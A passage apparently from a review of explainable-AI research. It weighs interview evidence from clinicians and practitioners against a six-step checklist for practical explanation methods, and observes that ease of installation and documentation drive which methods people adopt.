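| Identify the audience | 15 of 34 struggled to explain results to end users (Moshkovitz and colleagues) | Strong |
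| Propose concrete actions | 10 of 14 clinicians wanted information they could act on (Rahman and colleagues); 13 of 34 had trouble fitting explanations into their work (Moshkovitz and colleagues) | Strong |
| Test the proposed action | 9 of 14 clinicians linked their trust to evidence and clinical usefulness (Rahman and colleagues) | Partial, because they meant the whole system |
| Evaluate in realistic settings | One doctor wanted proof from a hospital like his or her own (Rahman and colleagues); usual methods failed on large models (Dhaini and colleagues) | Partial |
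| Measure practical success, including against simpler baselines | Requests for useful explanations, but little about baselines | Weak |

Benchmarks and experiments support the last step, comparison with baselines, much more strongly than interviews do, because simpler methods often did as well or better. Someone who uses feature attribution every day may never have compared it with showing no explanation, and so would have no reason to mention baselines to an interviewer.

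The interviews also suggest a need to maintain software and help people use it, which none of the six steps in the checklist covers, although Orgad and colleagues elsewhere advise researchers to provide code or explicit instructions. Maintenance and support affect which methods people adopt. When Moshkovitz and colleagues asked why respondents had chosen a method, 18 of the 34 cited ease of implementation or good documentation and 16 cited popularity, while only ten cited rigorous research. A researcher could complete all six steps and still lose users to a less reliable method that is easier to install.
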